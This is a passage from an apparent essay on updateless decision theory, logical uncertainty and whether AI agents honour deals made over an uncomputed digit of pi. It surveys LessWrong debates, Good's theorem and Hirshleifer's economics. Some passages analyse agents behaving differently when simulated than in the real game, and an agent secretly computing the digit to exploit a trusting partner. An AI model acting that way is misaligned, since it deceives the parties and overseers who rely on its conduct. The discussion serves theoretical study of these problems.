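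#### Revealing information on conditions

An agent may be reluctant to let others read its program. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 does not know whether country 2 has a weak or a strong army. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Suppose a weak army wins 30% of the time, a strong one wins 70%, and war costs each side a tenth of the territory's value. If country 1 thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that the army is strong, it offers only a fifth of the territory. A strong country 2 rejects the offer, and the countries fight. Country 2 can avoid war by admitting the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to offering 70% to a strong opponent and not attacking the weak point, which leaves both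 countries better off than if they had fought.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's general model, each player has a private type, and all players share a prior over the types. Each player submits a device that can make the player's action and the disclosure of its type depend on the other players' devices. Disclosure must be truthful, and the players also have a trusted source of randomness. They prove a folk theorem that the devices can sustain in equilibrium every feasible set of expected payoffs in which each type of each player gets at least what it could secure against punishment by the others. The others must choose the punishment without knowing the punished player's type and without revealing their own types to that player.

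The proof uses devices that cooperate only with one exact combination of devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version with programs that simulate each other. These programs accept a wider range of partners but are slightly exploitable. A program must not be able to detect how deep it is in a chain of simulations, because otherwise it could cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game. A program that secretly calculates a digit gains the same advantage.

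Whether the theorem supports the deal between A and B depends on when they submit their devices. If neither has calculated the digit and both consider odd and even equally likely, the digit is not part of either player's type. Each can secure an expected 0.5 units by keeping whatever control it wins, so a full exchange, worth 5 to each, is an equilibrium. If A calculates the digit before choosing a device and learns that it has won, that knowledge is part of its type. A can then secure 1 unit however B punishes it, but would get nothing under the exchange, so the theorem rules out the exchange even if B still considers odd and even equally likely.

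## Whether the deal binds once the answer is known

Suppose A can be sure that B would have handed over control if the digit had been even. A has calculated that the digit is odd, and A now holds control. B has nothing to offer in return, and nothing forces A to keep its side of the deal. The deal therefore binds A only if A has its own reason to carry out a plan that looked good before it knew the digit.

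### Writing a successor

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, argued in March 2012 that A has such a reason. He developed the argument in a chat with Wei Dai and posted it in the comments under *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* and in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* The argument uses counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, in which Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even and, if it is odd, gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid.

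1. A good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing in advance.
2. An AI that makes a commitment is in the same position as an AI that writes a successor, because in both cases it settles now how something will act later.
3. Let an AI that cannot compute the digit write a program P that will face the mugging. P will have as much computing power as it needs, and the AI receives whatever P wins or loses.
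4. The AI has only one thing to decide about P, which is whether P pays if Omega asks. It supplies a single bit.
5. Supplying that bit is the same as accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At even odds, paying is worth $4,950, as in the coin version, and refusing is worth nothing.
6. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi therefore writes a P that pays. By the first step, an AI in P's position should pay too, even though it can see that the digit is even.

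The same argument applies to A and B. If each writes its successor before it knows the digit, the bit determines whether that successor hands over control if it wins. Each agent expects a better outcome if both set the bit to yes than if both set it to no.

Slepnev found the conclusion startling. To P, the request looks like a demand for money on the grounds that 2+2=4. If P should pay anyway, an AI has to keep caring about impossible worlds for as long as it runs, in proportion to how likely they seemed to its builder. But if P should refuse, a weak AI that follows the theory will want to replace itself with a strong AI that does not. Slepnev also allowed that the argument might only show that it is odd to represent logical uncertainty with probabilities.

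Steps 3 to 5 concern an AI that doesn't know the digit, and they are hard to dispute. The first step extends the result to an agent that does know it. One commenter under Slepnev's post asked for a proof that it always benefits agents to do what they would have committed to. Another answered that no such proof is possible, because there could be a universe where agents are penalized for behaving this way. The principle is an assumption, though it may still work better than its rivals in most situations, as a third commenter thought.

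The assumption that an agent will honour the deal is also a stronger one if the agent had no designer who was ignorant of the answer. In Wei Dai's story, the paperclip maximiser just wakes up. A commenter there argued only that if a builder with limited computing power had made it to get paperclips, the builder would have made it accept the deal. Without such a builder, the maximiser has to honour a commitment that nobody was ever in a position to make.

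### Using what both parties know

Nesov answered that agents can coordinate using the knowledge they share now, without going back to what they knew earlier. After a coin toss, a player who sees heads and a player who sees tails differ by one piece of information, which tells each of them which player it is. They can set that piece aside, agree on a joint plan, and then each apply the plan to what it saw. A digit of pi is different because both parties can calculate it, so Nesov concluded that they may use it when they choose the plan. The plan then gives no weight to the world in which the digit is even, because that world does not exist, and the paperclip maximiser keeps everything.

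Wei Dai replied with the version in which Omega lets the agent replace itself before learning the digit. An agent that followed Nesov's rule would have good reason to accept, and would then stop following the rule. Nesov first asked what the replacement could achieve, since the agent could make the same decision later with more knowledge. He then said Wei Dai had convinced him that he was confused. He was troubled that learning the digit seems to make both parties worse off, whatever the digit is. A winner who knows it has won can get only 10^10, and a loser who knows it has lost gets nothing, but if neither knows the digit, each can expect 5×10^19.

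He tried to recover the larger prize with a plan among four agents: the actual winner and loser, and their counterparts in the impossible world. If all four ignore what they do not have in common, including the digit, they can agree to exchange control. He later changed his mind again, reasoning that only the loser could ever receive the 10^20 and only a winner who did not know its position would give it away. Since knowledge makes the winner stronger and the loser weaker, he did not find it surprising that the prize disappears. He then withdrew this argument too, in a note added to the same comment.

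Under Slepnev's post, Nesov leaned towards not paying. His reason was that an updateless agent normally works with a fixed collection of possible worlds and learns from an observation only where it is in that collection, but it can learn from a mathematical fact which worlds belong in the collection. After learning such a fact, the agent will judge the whole policy differently than it did at the start, and Nesov did not know how it should balance the two judgments. He also tested the fourth step of the successor argument by suggesting that P could make its action depend on the digit. A commenter pointed out that Omega makes its request only if the digit is even, so P would learn nothing more from a calculation once it had received the request. Nesov accepted that there was only one bit, and said it should be "don't cooperate".

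Slepnev's best answer to this was that roughly half of all logical coins come up each way, so an agent that always pays does better across all such problems. Nesov replied that this changes the problem. A rule of never paying does best in each case taken alone, and if the agent is choosing for many cases together, the thought experiment should describe all of them. Slepnev agreed, so both accept that an agent has a reason to pay if it expects many such offers, each on a different digit. They still disagreed about a single offer.

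The disagreement is about what A's 50-50 odds mean. Slepnev described a logical prior as a record of how much the creator cares about different mathematical possibilities. If a weight of one half measures how much A cares about what happens when the digit is even, calculating the digit gives A no reason to change the weight, and the deal binds. If the weight reflects only A's ignorance, A should drop it after learning the digit. Nesov's comparison of logical uncertainty with uncertainty about one's own values is compatible with either reading. The successor argument doesn't show which reading is right, because an AI that does not yet know the digit writes the same P in both cases.

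Some people have since treated coins and digits differently. A commenter on Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, proposed that agents should stick to their prior about physics but learn about logic in the ordinary way. This would bind A to a deal over a coin but not to one over a digit. Wei Dai's objection would still apply, because such an agent would want to replace itself before learning the digit.

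### Striking a new bargain

Perplexed, the commenter who had criticised Armstrong's fixed-weight result in 2010, raised a doubt that applies to deals about coin flips as well as uncomputed digits. Perplexed argued that people invented fairness so that agents with different aims could cooperate, and asked why the parties shouldn't agree on new terms if new information makes the old ones look wrong. Otherwise, one party may have no reason to cooperate except a promise it made when it knew less. Perplexed knew that cooperative game theory assumes parties can enforce commitments for free, but was puzzled that they would want to make them.

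However, a new bargain needs both parties' consent. After A wins, the deal gives B 10 units and A none. Every other arrangement gives B less, so B will not agree to a change. A can abandon the deal, but it cannot renegotiate it unless B fears that A will abandon it anyway. If both parties foresee that the winner will abandon the deal, they lose the gain from dealing early. The commitments, which Perplexed described as IOUs that the parties print and trade with each other, are worthless to their holders if the issuer can cancel them when they fall due.

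This explains why A would want to bind itself before the result is known. It doesn't explain why A would keep the deal after learning that it has won, unless A also accepts Slepnev's first step. Perplexed's question is therefore harder to answer when the parties have no way to enforce the deal.

### How much ignorance should count

If A should act as if it still did not know the millionth digit of pi, it is unclear why it should not do the same for the first digit, or for 1+1=2. Slepnev suggested looking for the earliest moment when anybody could have made a general commitment on the AI's behalf, which he took to be when programmers build it. The programmers know that 1+1=2 and that pi begins with 3, but not whether the millionth digit is odd, so their AI may keep treating the millionth digit as unknown but need not do so for the other facts.

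This rule gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on accidents. A programmer who looked up the millionth digit the day before building the AI would release it from every deal that depended on that digit. The rule is also hard to apply to two agents with different builders. If B's builders knew the digit, they knew whether B would lose (odd) or win (even), and if they knew it would win, they would never have written a B that hands over control. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* noticed more generally that two updateless agents that would otherwise have cooperated might fail to do so only because their priors were fixed at different times. A and B would therefore have to rely on facts that neither set of builders knew.

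Another proposal, raised earlier in connection with proof length, is to count only facts that are harder to settle than simple facts about the agents. This excludes 1+1=2 without referring to anyone's history, but the required difficulty changes as the agents grow more complicated.

A third stopping point depends on how the fact was chosen. One participant in the 2012 discussion doubted that anyone would have to accept bargains conditional on 2+2=5. Another described an Omega that rewards the player if a certain digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5, numbers it chose by a whimsical rule about ten fingers and the letters of the alphabet. The first participant replied that if they could verify this rule, they would assign the reward a probability of 0.3, even if Omega used the tenth digit, which anyone can look up. They concluded that one should keep paying even when the result looks as obvious as 2+2=4,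 as long as Omega had made an honest attempt at randomness.

On this view, the test is the same regardless of how easy the fact is: nobody may have used the answer to choose a question that would cost A money. The parity of 1+1 fails in practice because anyone who picks that question already knows the answer. A distant digit fails too if Omega searched for one that suited Omega. The test also protects A from a partner that proposes one losing deal after another, but to apply it, A has to find out how Omega chose the question.

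A comment under *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (March 2026), a post about cooperation between agents that cannot affect one another, suggests treating a signed contract as an agent in its own right. The parties may use what they know when they decide whether to sign, but after that the contract follows a single policy across all the situations its signatories might be in. If A and B do this, what matters is what neither of them knew when they signed, so they don't have to imagine being ignorant of arithmetic. The paperclip maximiser in Wei Dai's original story would be free to keep the universe, because it signed no contract.

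### Choosing a program to run

An agent that follows the procedure Slepnev described in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* keeps such deals by choosing among programs. It uses the logical prior it inherits from its creators to estimate the utility of running each candidate program. It then runs the program with the highest estimate, with any observations it has made as input, and returns the program's output.

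Slepnev called this UDT1.5 instead of giving it a whole version number because it might be wrong. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to a theory in which the digit is odd and one in which it is even. We can then compare the mugging with a plain bet that wins $3 if the digit is odd and loses $2 if it is even.

| Program | Expected value in the plain bet | Expected value in the mugging |
|---|---|---|
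| Say yes without calculating | $0.50 | $4,950 |
| Say no | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate the digit and say yes only if it is odd | $1.50 | $0 |

In the plain bet, what the agent does after an even digit does not affect what it receives after an odd one, so a program that calculates the digit first can take the $3 in one case and avoid the loss in the other. In the mugging, Omega gives the agent $10,000 for an odd digit only if the agent would pay after an even one. A program that calculates the digit and acts on it will refuse to pay when the digit is even, so Omega will not reward it when the digit is odd.

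UDT1.5 allows the agent to calculate the digit. A program that calculates it and then pays regardless of the result also scores $4,950. But the result does not change the weights of the two theories, so the agent still judges programs as its creators would have. If A follows this procedure, it can know that it has won and still hand over control, because that policy scores 5 and keeping control scores 0.5.

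The table assumes that the sampled proofs predict Omega correctly in both theories. The builders also have to get the weights right the first time. If they give weight to a foolish theory, the agent will make sacrifices for it forever, whatever it later discovers.

### Choosing a policy early

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gets a similar result from a logical inductor, the market in mathematical sentences described earlier. An agent that has to act on day n uses the prices of a much earlier day, f(n), to choose a policy, which is a program that reads the prices of day n and returns an action. The agent can therefore use everything it has learned by day n, but its earlier beliefs determine how. It also occasionally tries a random policy, so that it does not keep a false belief about a policy it never uses.

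Suppose the inductor settles the digit on day 1,000 and A must act on day 5,000. If f gives day 500, the price of "the digit is odd" is still about 50 cents, so the best policy is to hand over control after a win. If f gives day 2,000, A already knows it has won and chooses a policy of keeping control. Demski finds that the agent comes to pay Omega in the mugging as long as the coin is too hard for the inductor to compute by day f(n).

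An earlier proposal, *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, compares two rules that use logical induction. Under the first, an agent estimates the utility of paying now, treats the coin as settled, and refuses. Under the second, it picks the policy with the highest average reward over all rounds so far, and pays. Demski objects that averaging makes the agent's choice depend on which other decisions someone put in the sequence. If the digits in A's past deals all happened to be odd, the average would count against handing over control. Early policy selection can justify a particular deal without such a sequence.

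Choosing a policy early also helps with a problem that Nesov and Wei Dai both thought resembled the digit-of-pi problem. A predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second, smaller prize. The agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can work out whether the money is there, and it is then tempted to take both. A predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. But if the agent chooses a policy of taking only the closed box, early enough for the predictor to follow that choice, it gets the money. Wei Dai thought the right action was clearer here than in his own problem.

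The method's weakness is the choice of f. If f grows slowly, the agent chooses its policy in greater ignorance and keeps more deals. But its early beliefs are also cruder, and it may take a long time to reach sensible policies. Demski considers this a real trade-off, because an agent that pays when the coin is easy to compute has to take stranger possibilities seriously. He calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance about where to stop. Wei Dai's question about 1+1=2 also applies to the choice of f, since a sufficiently early stage of the inductor has no reliable beliefs about addition either.

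One commenter suggested avoiding this by detecting muggings at the very beginning and deciding immediately what to do, but Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognise a mugging. Another suggested using a still earlier stage to decide how to use the early stage. According to a later reply, this gives more protection against learning too much but risks foolish choices based on even less knowledge. Neither suggestion removes the need to decide how fast f should grow.

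#### The troll and the bridge

Demski also describes a case in which no choice of f helps. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as one of its random experiments. Crossing on purpose would be safe. The agent can nevertheless reason as follows:

1. Suppose I could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. I would then cross only as an experiment.
2. The troll blows up the bridge in exactly those cases, so crossing would indeed lead to an explosion.
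3. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing leads to an explosion, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, so crossing leads to an explosion.

From then on the agent avoids the bridge except when it experiments, and its experiments seem to confirm the belief. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments. Christiano suggested examining what happens when a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth wants to cross. If the argument is right, an agent's own reasoning can lead it to reject a good policy, so policy selection does not guarantee that A will choose the exchange even when it is better.

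#### Directing a stronger agent

Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (October 2017) explains why this is harder with digits than with coins. In the standard models, an updateless agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only from observation. Since it never gets any cleverer, it can list in advance what to do after each observation, and its later selves can follow the list without thinking. An agent that also learns mathematics grows cleverer over time, and its early self cannot list every theorem it might discover and the right response to each. It has to choose a complicated program and hand control to it.

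The agent's early self is a weak agent directing a stronger later self that it does not understand. Garrabrant treats this as the same kind of problem as getting a powerful AI to do what a human wants. To avoid conflict between its earlier and later selves, the agent needs a single centre of control that is simple enough for the early self to follow and that the powerful later self keeps working for.

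Slepnev's argument avoids this difficulty because the mugging depends on one bit. "Hand over control if you win" is an instruction A can understand before it knows the digit, and its successor can carry it out without interpretation. But to follow a general instruction to honour every deal A would have made, the successor has to work out what a less capable agent would have agreed to, and A cannot check whether it has done so correctly. Demski's method has a related drawback, because the early stage fixes the policy permanently and the agent cannot keep thinking about which policy to use unless the policy itself allows it.

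### Revising the prior for new possibilities

Both procedures hold an agent to its early beliefs, even if those beliefs left something out. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (July 2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin considered agents that may fail to conceive of a possibility, as a player might not know about a rule of a board game. They worry that advanced AI systems, trying to get ahead of each other, will rush into commitments before they have thought of everything that matters.

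In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that knows her policy and moves first. If both dare, they crash, and Alice gets −10. If she swerves when the predictor dares, she gets −1. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will always dare, which gives her 0. A crazy predictor always dares. If Alice thinks the predictor is crazy with probability p, her expected payoff from always daring is −10p, so she should swerve in response to a dare if p is above one tenth.

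Suppose Alice commits to daring before it occurs to her that the predictor might be crazy. The predictor then dares, and she thinks of this possibility. A closed-minded Alice ignores it and dares, while an open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given it at the outset. If her answer is one half, always daring had an expected payoff of −5, so she swerves. She still follows the policy that looks best from the outset, but she now judges it using the corrected probability.

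This makes her exploitable. A normal predictor that knows she is open-minded can deliberately dare to give her the idea, leaving her with −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version of the agent that refuses to revise its policy whenever doing so would allow such exploitation. They show that an agent cannot in general be both unexploitable and optimal by its corrected prior, and they prefer the optimal version.

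They leave logical uncertainty for later work, but we can apply the distinction to A. A had both parities in mind when it made the deal, so calculating the digit does not make it aware of a new possibility, and open-mindedness of this kind does not release it from the deal. But suppose A had never considered that Omega might have searched for a digit that lets A win, and now decides that it should have given this a probability of 90%. By the earlier calculation for a rigged digit, the exchange was worth only 0.5 units to A and keeping control was worth 0.95, so A would keep control. B has to worry that A, if it wins, will look hard for such oversights.

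#### An agent that never stops paying

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives a different reason for revising the prior. In its example, Omega asks the agent for another $100 every week, always over the same digit of pi. If the digit had come out the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week to an agent that pays when asked. If it was right to pay once, the same calculation supports paying every time, and an updateless agent keeps paying forever. Demski expects many readers to feel by the hundredth week that they are wasting money on a world that is not real.

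Demski also worries, more generally, that updateless agents may be unable to learn. An agent that has to discover what world it is in needs a broad prior, and a broad prior includes strange possibilities. He imagines one such possibility, a world of lizards that reward creatures for acting on what they have learned. If the prior gives this world enough weight, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse Omega for the sake of the rewards it would get in the lizard world. Seeing that it is on Earth does not change its decision, because it never uses observations to lower the weight of other worlds.

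As a remedy, Demski proposes a possible requirement called Eventual Learning, though he does not fully endorse it. At time t, the agent follows the policy that looks best according to the beliefs it held at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. The agent lags behind the evidence, as in early policy selection, but eventually takes every fact into account. If f grows slowly enough, the agent should still pay Omega when each request concerns a new digit, but it stops paying if the requests always concern the same digit.

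For A and B, it therefore matters how A delivers its side of the deal. If A has to hand over control once, soon after it learns the digit, it may still be acting on its earlier beliefs, in which case it will keep the deal. If it has to deliver in instalments over many years, it will eventually stop. B can foresee this, so a deal in instalments is worth less to B from the start.

Wei Dai was not convinced by these examples and saw nothing wrong with continuing to pay. He pointed out in the comments that an ordinary agent can also have strange beliefs, such as that a god will reward it after death for avoiding apples. A reasonable prior would give such ideas little weight for either kind of agent. Demski agreed that the problems are similar but thought that updateless agents are affected more. Martín Soto argued that no general solution exists, because for any particular fact, an agent either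 acts on it and loses whatever it could have gained by ignoring it, or ignores it and stays committed to a policy that may be bad. Demski answered that an agent facing many requests can accept some of them and get part of the benefit of each approach.

### Bargaining among hypotheses

Demski's example of accepting only some requests uses Nash's bargaining solution, with the two possible results of the coin as the parties. Omega will visit five times, and the player starts with $500. A player who maximizes the product of its wealth in the two cases should pay twice.

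| Times the player pays | Wealth if the coin favours the player | Wealth if it does not | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

This result depends on a disagreement point of zero in both cases. If the player can fall back on refusing Omega and keeping its $500, any payment leaves it worse off in the case where Omega asks, so Nash's solution permits no payment. Demski acknowledges that the player gains nothing from the arrangement in the case where it pays, so it would agree there only as part of some larger bargain.

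His *Geometric UDT*, from November 2025, turns the idea into a definite rule. It divides the prior into hypotheses. The disagreement point is what each hypothesis would get if the agent simply acted on what it learned, and the agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that point. According to LessWrong's page on the subject, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, this was the most recent of only three posts on the idea.

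The rule addresses a problem that came up when Slepnev questioned the 2024 essay. He described two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000, and a long computation that reveals which is which. An updateless agent will do the computation and open the right envelope if it has time, and otherwise leave both closed, so it seems to learn all it needs. Demski replied that this fails when a hypothesis also cares about what happens in worlds where it is false. Suppose an AI is equally unsure whether it should value rainbows or puppies, and will later find out. It could fill a universe with rainbows worth 100 or with puppies worth 90. If each hypothesis cares only about its own world, the AI does best by making whichever it learns it should value, for an average of 95. If each cares equally about both worlds, making rainbows in both is worth 200 to one hypothesis and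 0 to the other, for an average of 100. An updateless AI then makes rainbows even after it learns that it should value puppies. Geometric UDT rules this out because the puppy hypothesis would get less than the 90 it gets when the AI acts on what it learns.

In the discussion under *Geometric UDT*, Demski accepted that the AI should make rainbows if the even split describes what its designers prefer. His rule is for cases where the split describes their uncertainty about their preferences. His critic asked whether this distinction still holds if, under both hypotheses, both worlds matter equally. The same distinction separates Slepnev's reading of A's even odds from the reading that they reflect only ignorance.

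In the one-and-ten example, whether the rule makes the deal binding depends on how someone divides A's prior into hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis is that the digit is odd and another is that it is even. If the digit is odd, A keeps 1 unit by acting on what it learns and 0 by handing over control, so the odd hypothesis is enough to block the deal. A could make up the loss with a second deal on the same digit with the roles reversed. It would then give up 1 unit and receive 10 whether the digit was odd or even, but A and B would both want that pair of deals even if they already knew the digit. If instead a single hypothesis assigns equal probability to odd and even, its expected gain from the exchange is 4.5 units, and A hands over control.

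### Whether an agent would keep the procedure

Wei Dai objected to Nesov that before an agent gains new knowledge, it may want to replace itself with one that will ignore that knowledge. This objection applies to every procedure that lets an agent act on what it learns. In 2024, Demski answered that nobody had proved that updateless agents avoid this problem. An agent with a broad and ignorant prior might rewrite itself because of its ignorance. In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai recalled that in the early days nobody knew UDT's open problems would stay open for so long.

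The first results came the following year, when *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched theorems about when agents that maximise expected utility preserve their own properties over time, including agents that use several versions of updateless decision theory. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up on a personal website, they prove that one version of an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that it has a coherent prior and logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent already knows every digit of pi, so the theorem does not apply to A if A still has to calculate one. The follow-up proposes replacing omniscience with a condition on a logical inductor, under which the remaining error averages out to zero over a long run of learning. The follow-up has not been peer reviewed, and we could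 infer little about one deal on one digit from a long-run average.

The proofs also need an assumption about how the agent's choices relate to the rest of the world. A commenter under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* asked whether a person's decision to program an AI to act in a certain way is evidence about the same things as the AI's decision a thousand years later. The person probably reasons much as other people do, while the AI reasons more like other superintelligences. If so, the early agent may not want the later one to base its choice on what that choice indicates about others, and the two can disagree even if both are updateless. Demski replied that he would expect any such theorem to assume that this problem doesn't arise. A successor that inherits A's promise to B would have to satisfy that assumption too.

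## Whether it pays to do the computation

The procedures described so far let A compute the digit and then restrict what A may do with the answer. A and B could avoid the difficulty by making a deal before either computes the digit. This goes against the familiar principle that free, true information cannot make an agent worse off.

### Free information and a single agent

I. J. Good proved a version of this principle in 1967. An agent has to choose one of several acts, and it can first make an observation that costs nothing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof, which compares two sums:

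1. For each act j and each possible result k of the observation, let f(j, k) be the probability of k multiplied by the expected utility of doing j if the result is k.
2. An agent that does not look has to choose one act for all results. The most it can expect is the largest value of Σ_k f(j, k) that any single act j gives.
3. An agent that looks can choose the best act for each result separately, so it expects Σ_k max_j f(j, k).
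4. The sum in step 3 cannot be smaller than the one in step 2, because an agent that looks could still choose the same act whatever it saw. It is larger unless some single act is best after every result.

Suppose an agent can accept or refuse a plain bet that wins $10,000 if a given digit of pi is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An agent that accepts without calculating the digit expects to gain $4,950, the same amount as an agent that pays in counterfactual mugging.

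If it calculates the digit first and refuses after an even result, it expects

½ × $10,000 + ½ × $0 = $5,000.

The calculation is worth $50, so the agent should do it if it costs less than that.

Good's answer to one objection suggests why his theorem about new observations can also cover calculations. A. J. Ayer had asked in 1957 why people should use all the evidence they already have, a question the theorem did not seem to address. Good replied that the evidence one has is like a written record, and that consulting the record is also an observation. A digit of pi is likewise implicit in what the agent already knows, so we can treat the calculation as an observation with two possible results, provided the agent can give each a probability.

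An older argument, from a 1931 paper by the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson, assumes less about the agent's probabilities. Hosiasson considered a long series of bets. As Torsell reconstructs it, her first argument shows that if the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies, entering the series with more evidence never lowers the total winnings. For bets on whether digits are odd, this requires only that about half of them are, so nobody has to imagine that a particular digit might have been different.

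Good's proof assumes that the agent has exact probabilities, revises them in the standard way and maximises expected utility. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that, under the plausible existing theories of how agents with imprecise probabilities should decide, the theorem does not extend to them. A bargainer who can say only that the chance of an odd digit is between 30% and 70% therefore lacks Good's guarantee.

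Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false and examines the proof's assumptions. The important one for a bargainer is that each act has the same consequences whether or not the agent has looked at the result. The plain bet satisfies this assumption, but counterfactual mugging violates it because Omega's reward depends on what the agent would do after learning the digit. Bargaining also violates it if the other party's willingness to deal depends on what the agent knows.

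### Information that everyone receives

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, compared the value of information to one person with its value to a whole community. He distinguished foreknowledge of things everybody will eventually see, such as tomorrow's weather, from the discovery of things that stay hidden until somebody works them out. One of his examples of discovery was the millionth digit of pi.

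His main calculations concern foreknowledge. Everybody has 100 units of corn now. Next year they will each have 200 units if conditions are good, which has a 60% probability, and 80 if conditions are bad. People can trade claims to next year's corn that pay out only in good conditions or only in bad ones. Someone who secretly learns that conditions will be good can sell their claims to corn in bad conditions, which they know are worthless, and buy about 133 more units for good conditions. But if everybody learns this, prices adjust at once and people consume exactly what they would have consumed anyway. The information is therefore valuable to someone who alone has it, but the community should pay nothing for it.

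Everyone in this example is alike, so they have no risks to share. Suppose instead that one farmer will harvest 200 units in a wet year and 80 in a dry one, a second farmer will harvest the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally likely. If they agree in advance to pool their harvests, each gets 140 units for certain. If a free and accurate forecast reaches both of them before they sign, the farmer who expects 200 will refuse. With the logarithmic utility that Hirshleifer used, an even chance of 200 or 80 units is worth the same as getting 126.5 for certain, so each farmer loses the equivalent of 13.5 units because the forecast came too early. Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect.

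A and B have more to lose than the farmers, even if they don't dislike risk. The farmers harvest 280 units in total with or without the agreement. In the one-and-ten example, the winner produces 1 unit if it keeps control and 10 if it hands control over.

Information is more widely useful if it helps people decide what to produce. Hirshleifer also considered people who can give up one unit of corn now for 2.5 units next year, but must choose in advance whether the extra corn will grow in good conditions or in bad ones. At the original prices, everybody invests for bad conditions. Public news that conditions will be good leads them all to switch, so none of the investment is wasted. Someone who learns this secretly still invests for bad conditions, because they can sell the resulting claims to people who do not know they are worthless. Private knowledge here makes its owner richer without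 improving production.

### Four cases of the one-and-ten example

The order in which A and B compute and sign makes a large difference. Assume that a deal takes effect only if both sign it, is then binding, and requires the winner to hand over control.

In the first case, both parties compute the digit before they bargain. The winner gains nothing by signing an agreement, so it keeps its 1 unit. Before the computation, each party expected 0.5 units.

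In the second case, both parties sign and then compute the digit. Each expects 5. The computation now does no harm, and someone has to do it so they know who must hand over control.

In the third case, A computes the digit secretly before signing, and B signs without suspecting this. If the digit is odd, A holds control, refuses to sign and keeps 1 unit. If the digit is even, B holds control, so A signs and receives 10 units. A therefore expects

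½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5.

B's expected payoff is zero, because it has to hand over control when it wins and gets nothing when it loses. It would have expected 0.5 without negotiating. In gaining an extra half unit, A deprives B of all 5 units it expected from an honest deal.

If both parties compute secretly, the winner always refuses and each expects 0.5.

| | B signs without computing | B computes first |
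|---|---|---|
| A signs without computing | 5, 5 | 0, 5.5 |
| A computes first | 5.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in which A and B each chose between keeping control and handing it over. A binding contract removed that dilemma, but secret computation brings it back before the contract exists. If B is cautious, it can at least refuse to sign and expect 0.5.

In the fourth case, B has not computed the digit and is unsure whether A has. Let r be the probability that A has not, and suppose that they sign simultaneously. If B signs, it expects 5 units if A is ignorant and none if A is informed, or 5r units overall. If B does not sign, it expects 0.5 units. B therefore gains by signing only if r is greater than 0.1.

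B gains nothing by waiting to see whether A signs. An ignorant A always signs, while an informed A signs only when B holds control. After seeing A's signature, B should therefore assign probability 1/(1 + r) to holding control itself. If r is one half, this probability is two thirds, and B expects 0.67 units from refusing and 3.33 from signing. Refusing and signing are still equally good for B at r = 0.1, because if A does not sign, there is no deal whatever B does.

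B can tolerate a 90% suspicion that A has computed the digit, but A may have a strong incentive to compute it. Suppose A can do so secretly at a cost of c units, where c is less than 0.5, and B knows this but cannot compute the digit itself. If B always signed, computing would gain A half a unit before the cost, so A would compute and B would regret signing. If B never signed, A would have no reason to compute, and B could then safely sign. If A always signs when it doesn't know the digit, then in the only equilibrium A computes with probability 0.9 and B signs with probability 2c.

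When computing costs 0.1 units, B therefore signs only 20% of the time, and A expects 1.4. When it costs 0.01, B signs 2% of the time and A expects 0.59. B expects 0.5 in both cases. If computing costs more than 0.5, A has no reason to compute, B can sign safely, and each expects 5. A is thus worse off when it can compute the digit at little cost, even though it doesn't have to, because B knows that it can.

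### How a digit differs from an ordinary secret

The third and fourth cases have close counterparts in ordinary markets. Someone who has secretly taken a medical test may buy insurance only if the result is bad, and an insurer that suspects this will charge everybody more or refuse to sell. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) summarises what game theory predicts in such cases. If only one party has private information, it can capture most of the gains from trade. If both do, Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that, in general, no procedure guarantees every worthwhile trade when the parties must be willing to take part and to report their information honestly. The first two cases also have counterparts, since the farmers can receive their forecast before or after they agree to pool their harvests.

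A digit of pi is easier to learn secretly than most facts. A medical test requires a sample and a laboratory, and a spy needs access to a document, but agent A can compute the digit with only time and a processor. The parties also cannot protect themselves by delaying the event, as two people do when they bet before tossing a coin. If they can choose the digit, they can sign first and then pick a place in pi at random, or use a digit too distant for either of them to calculate. But in Wei Dai's problem, Omega has already chosen it.

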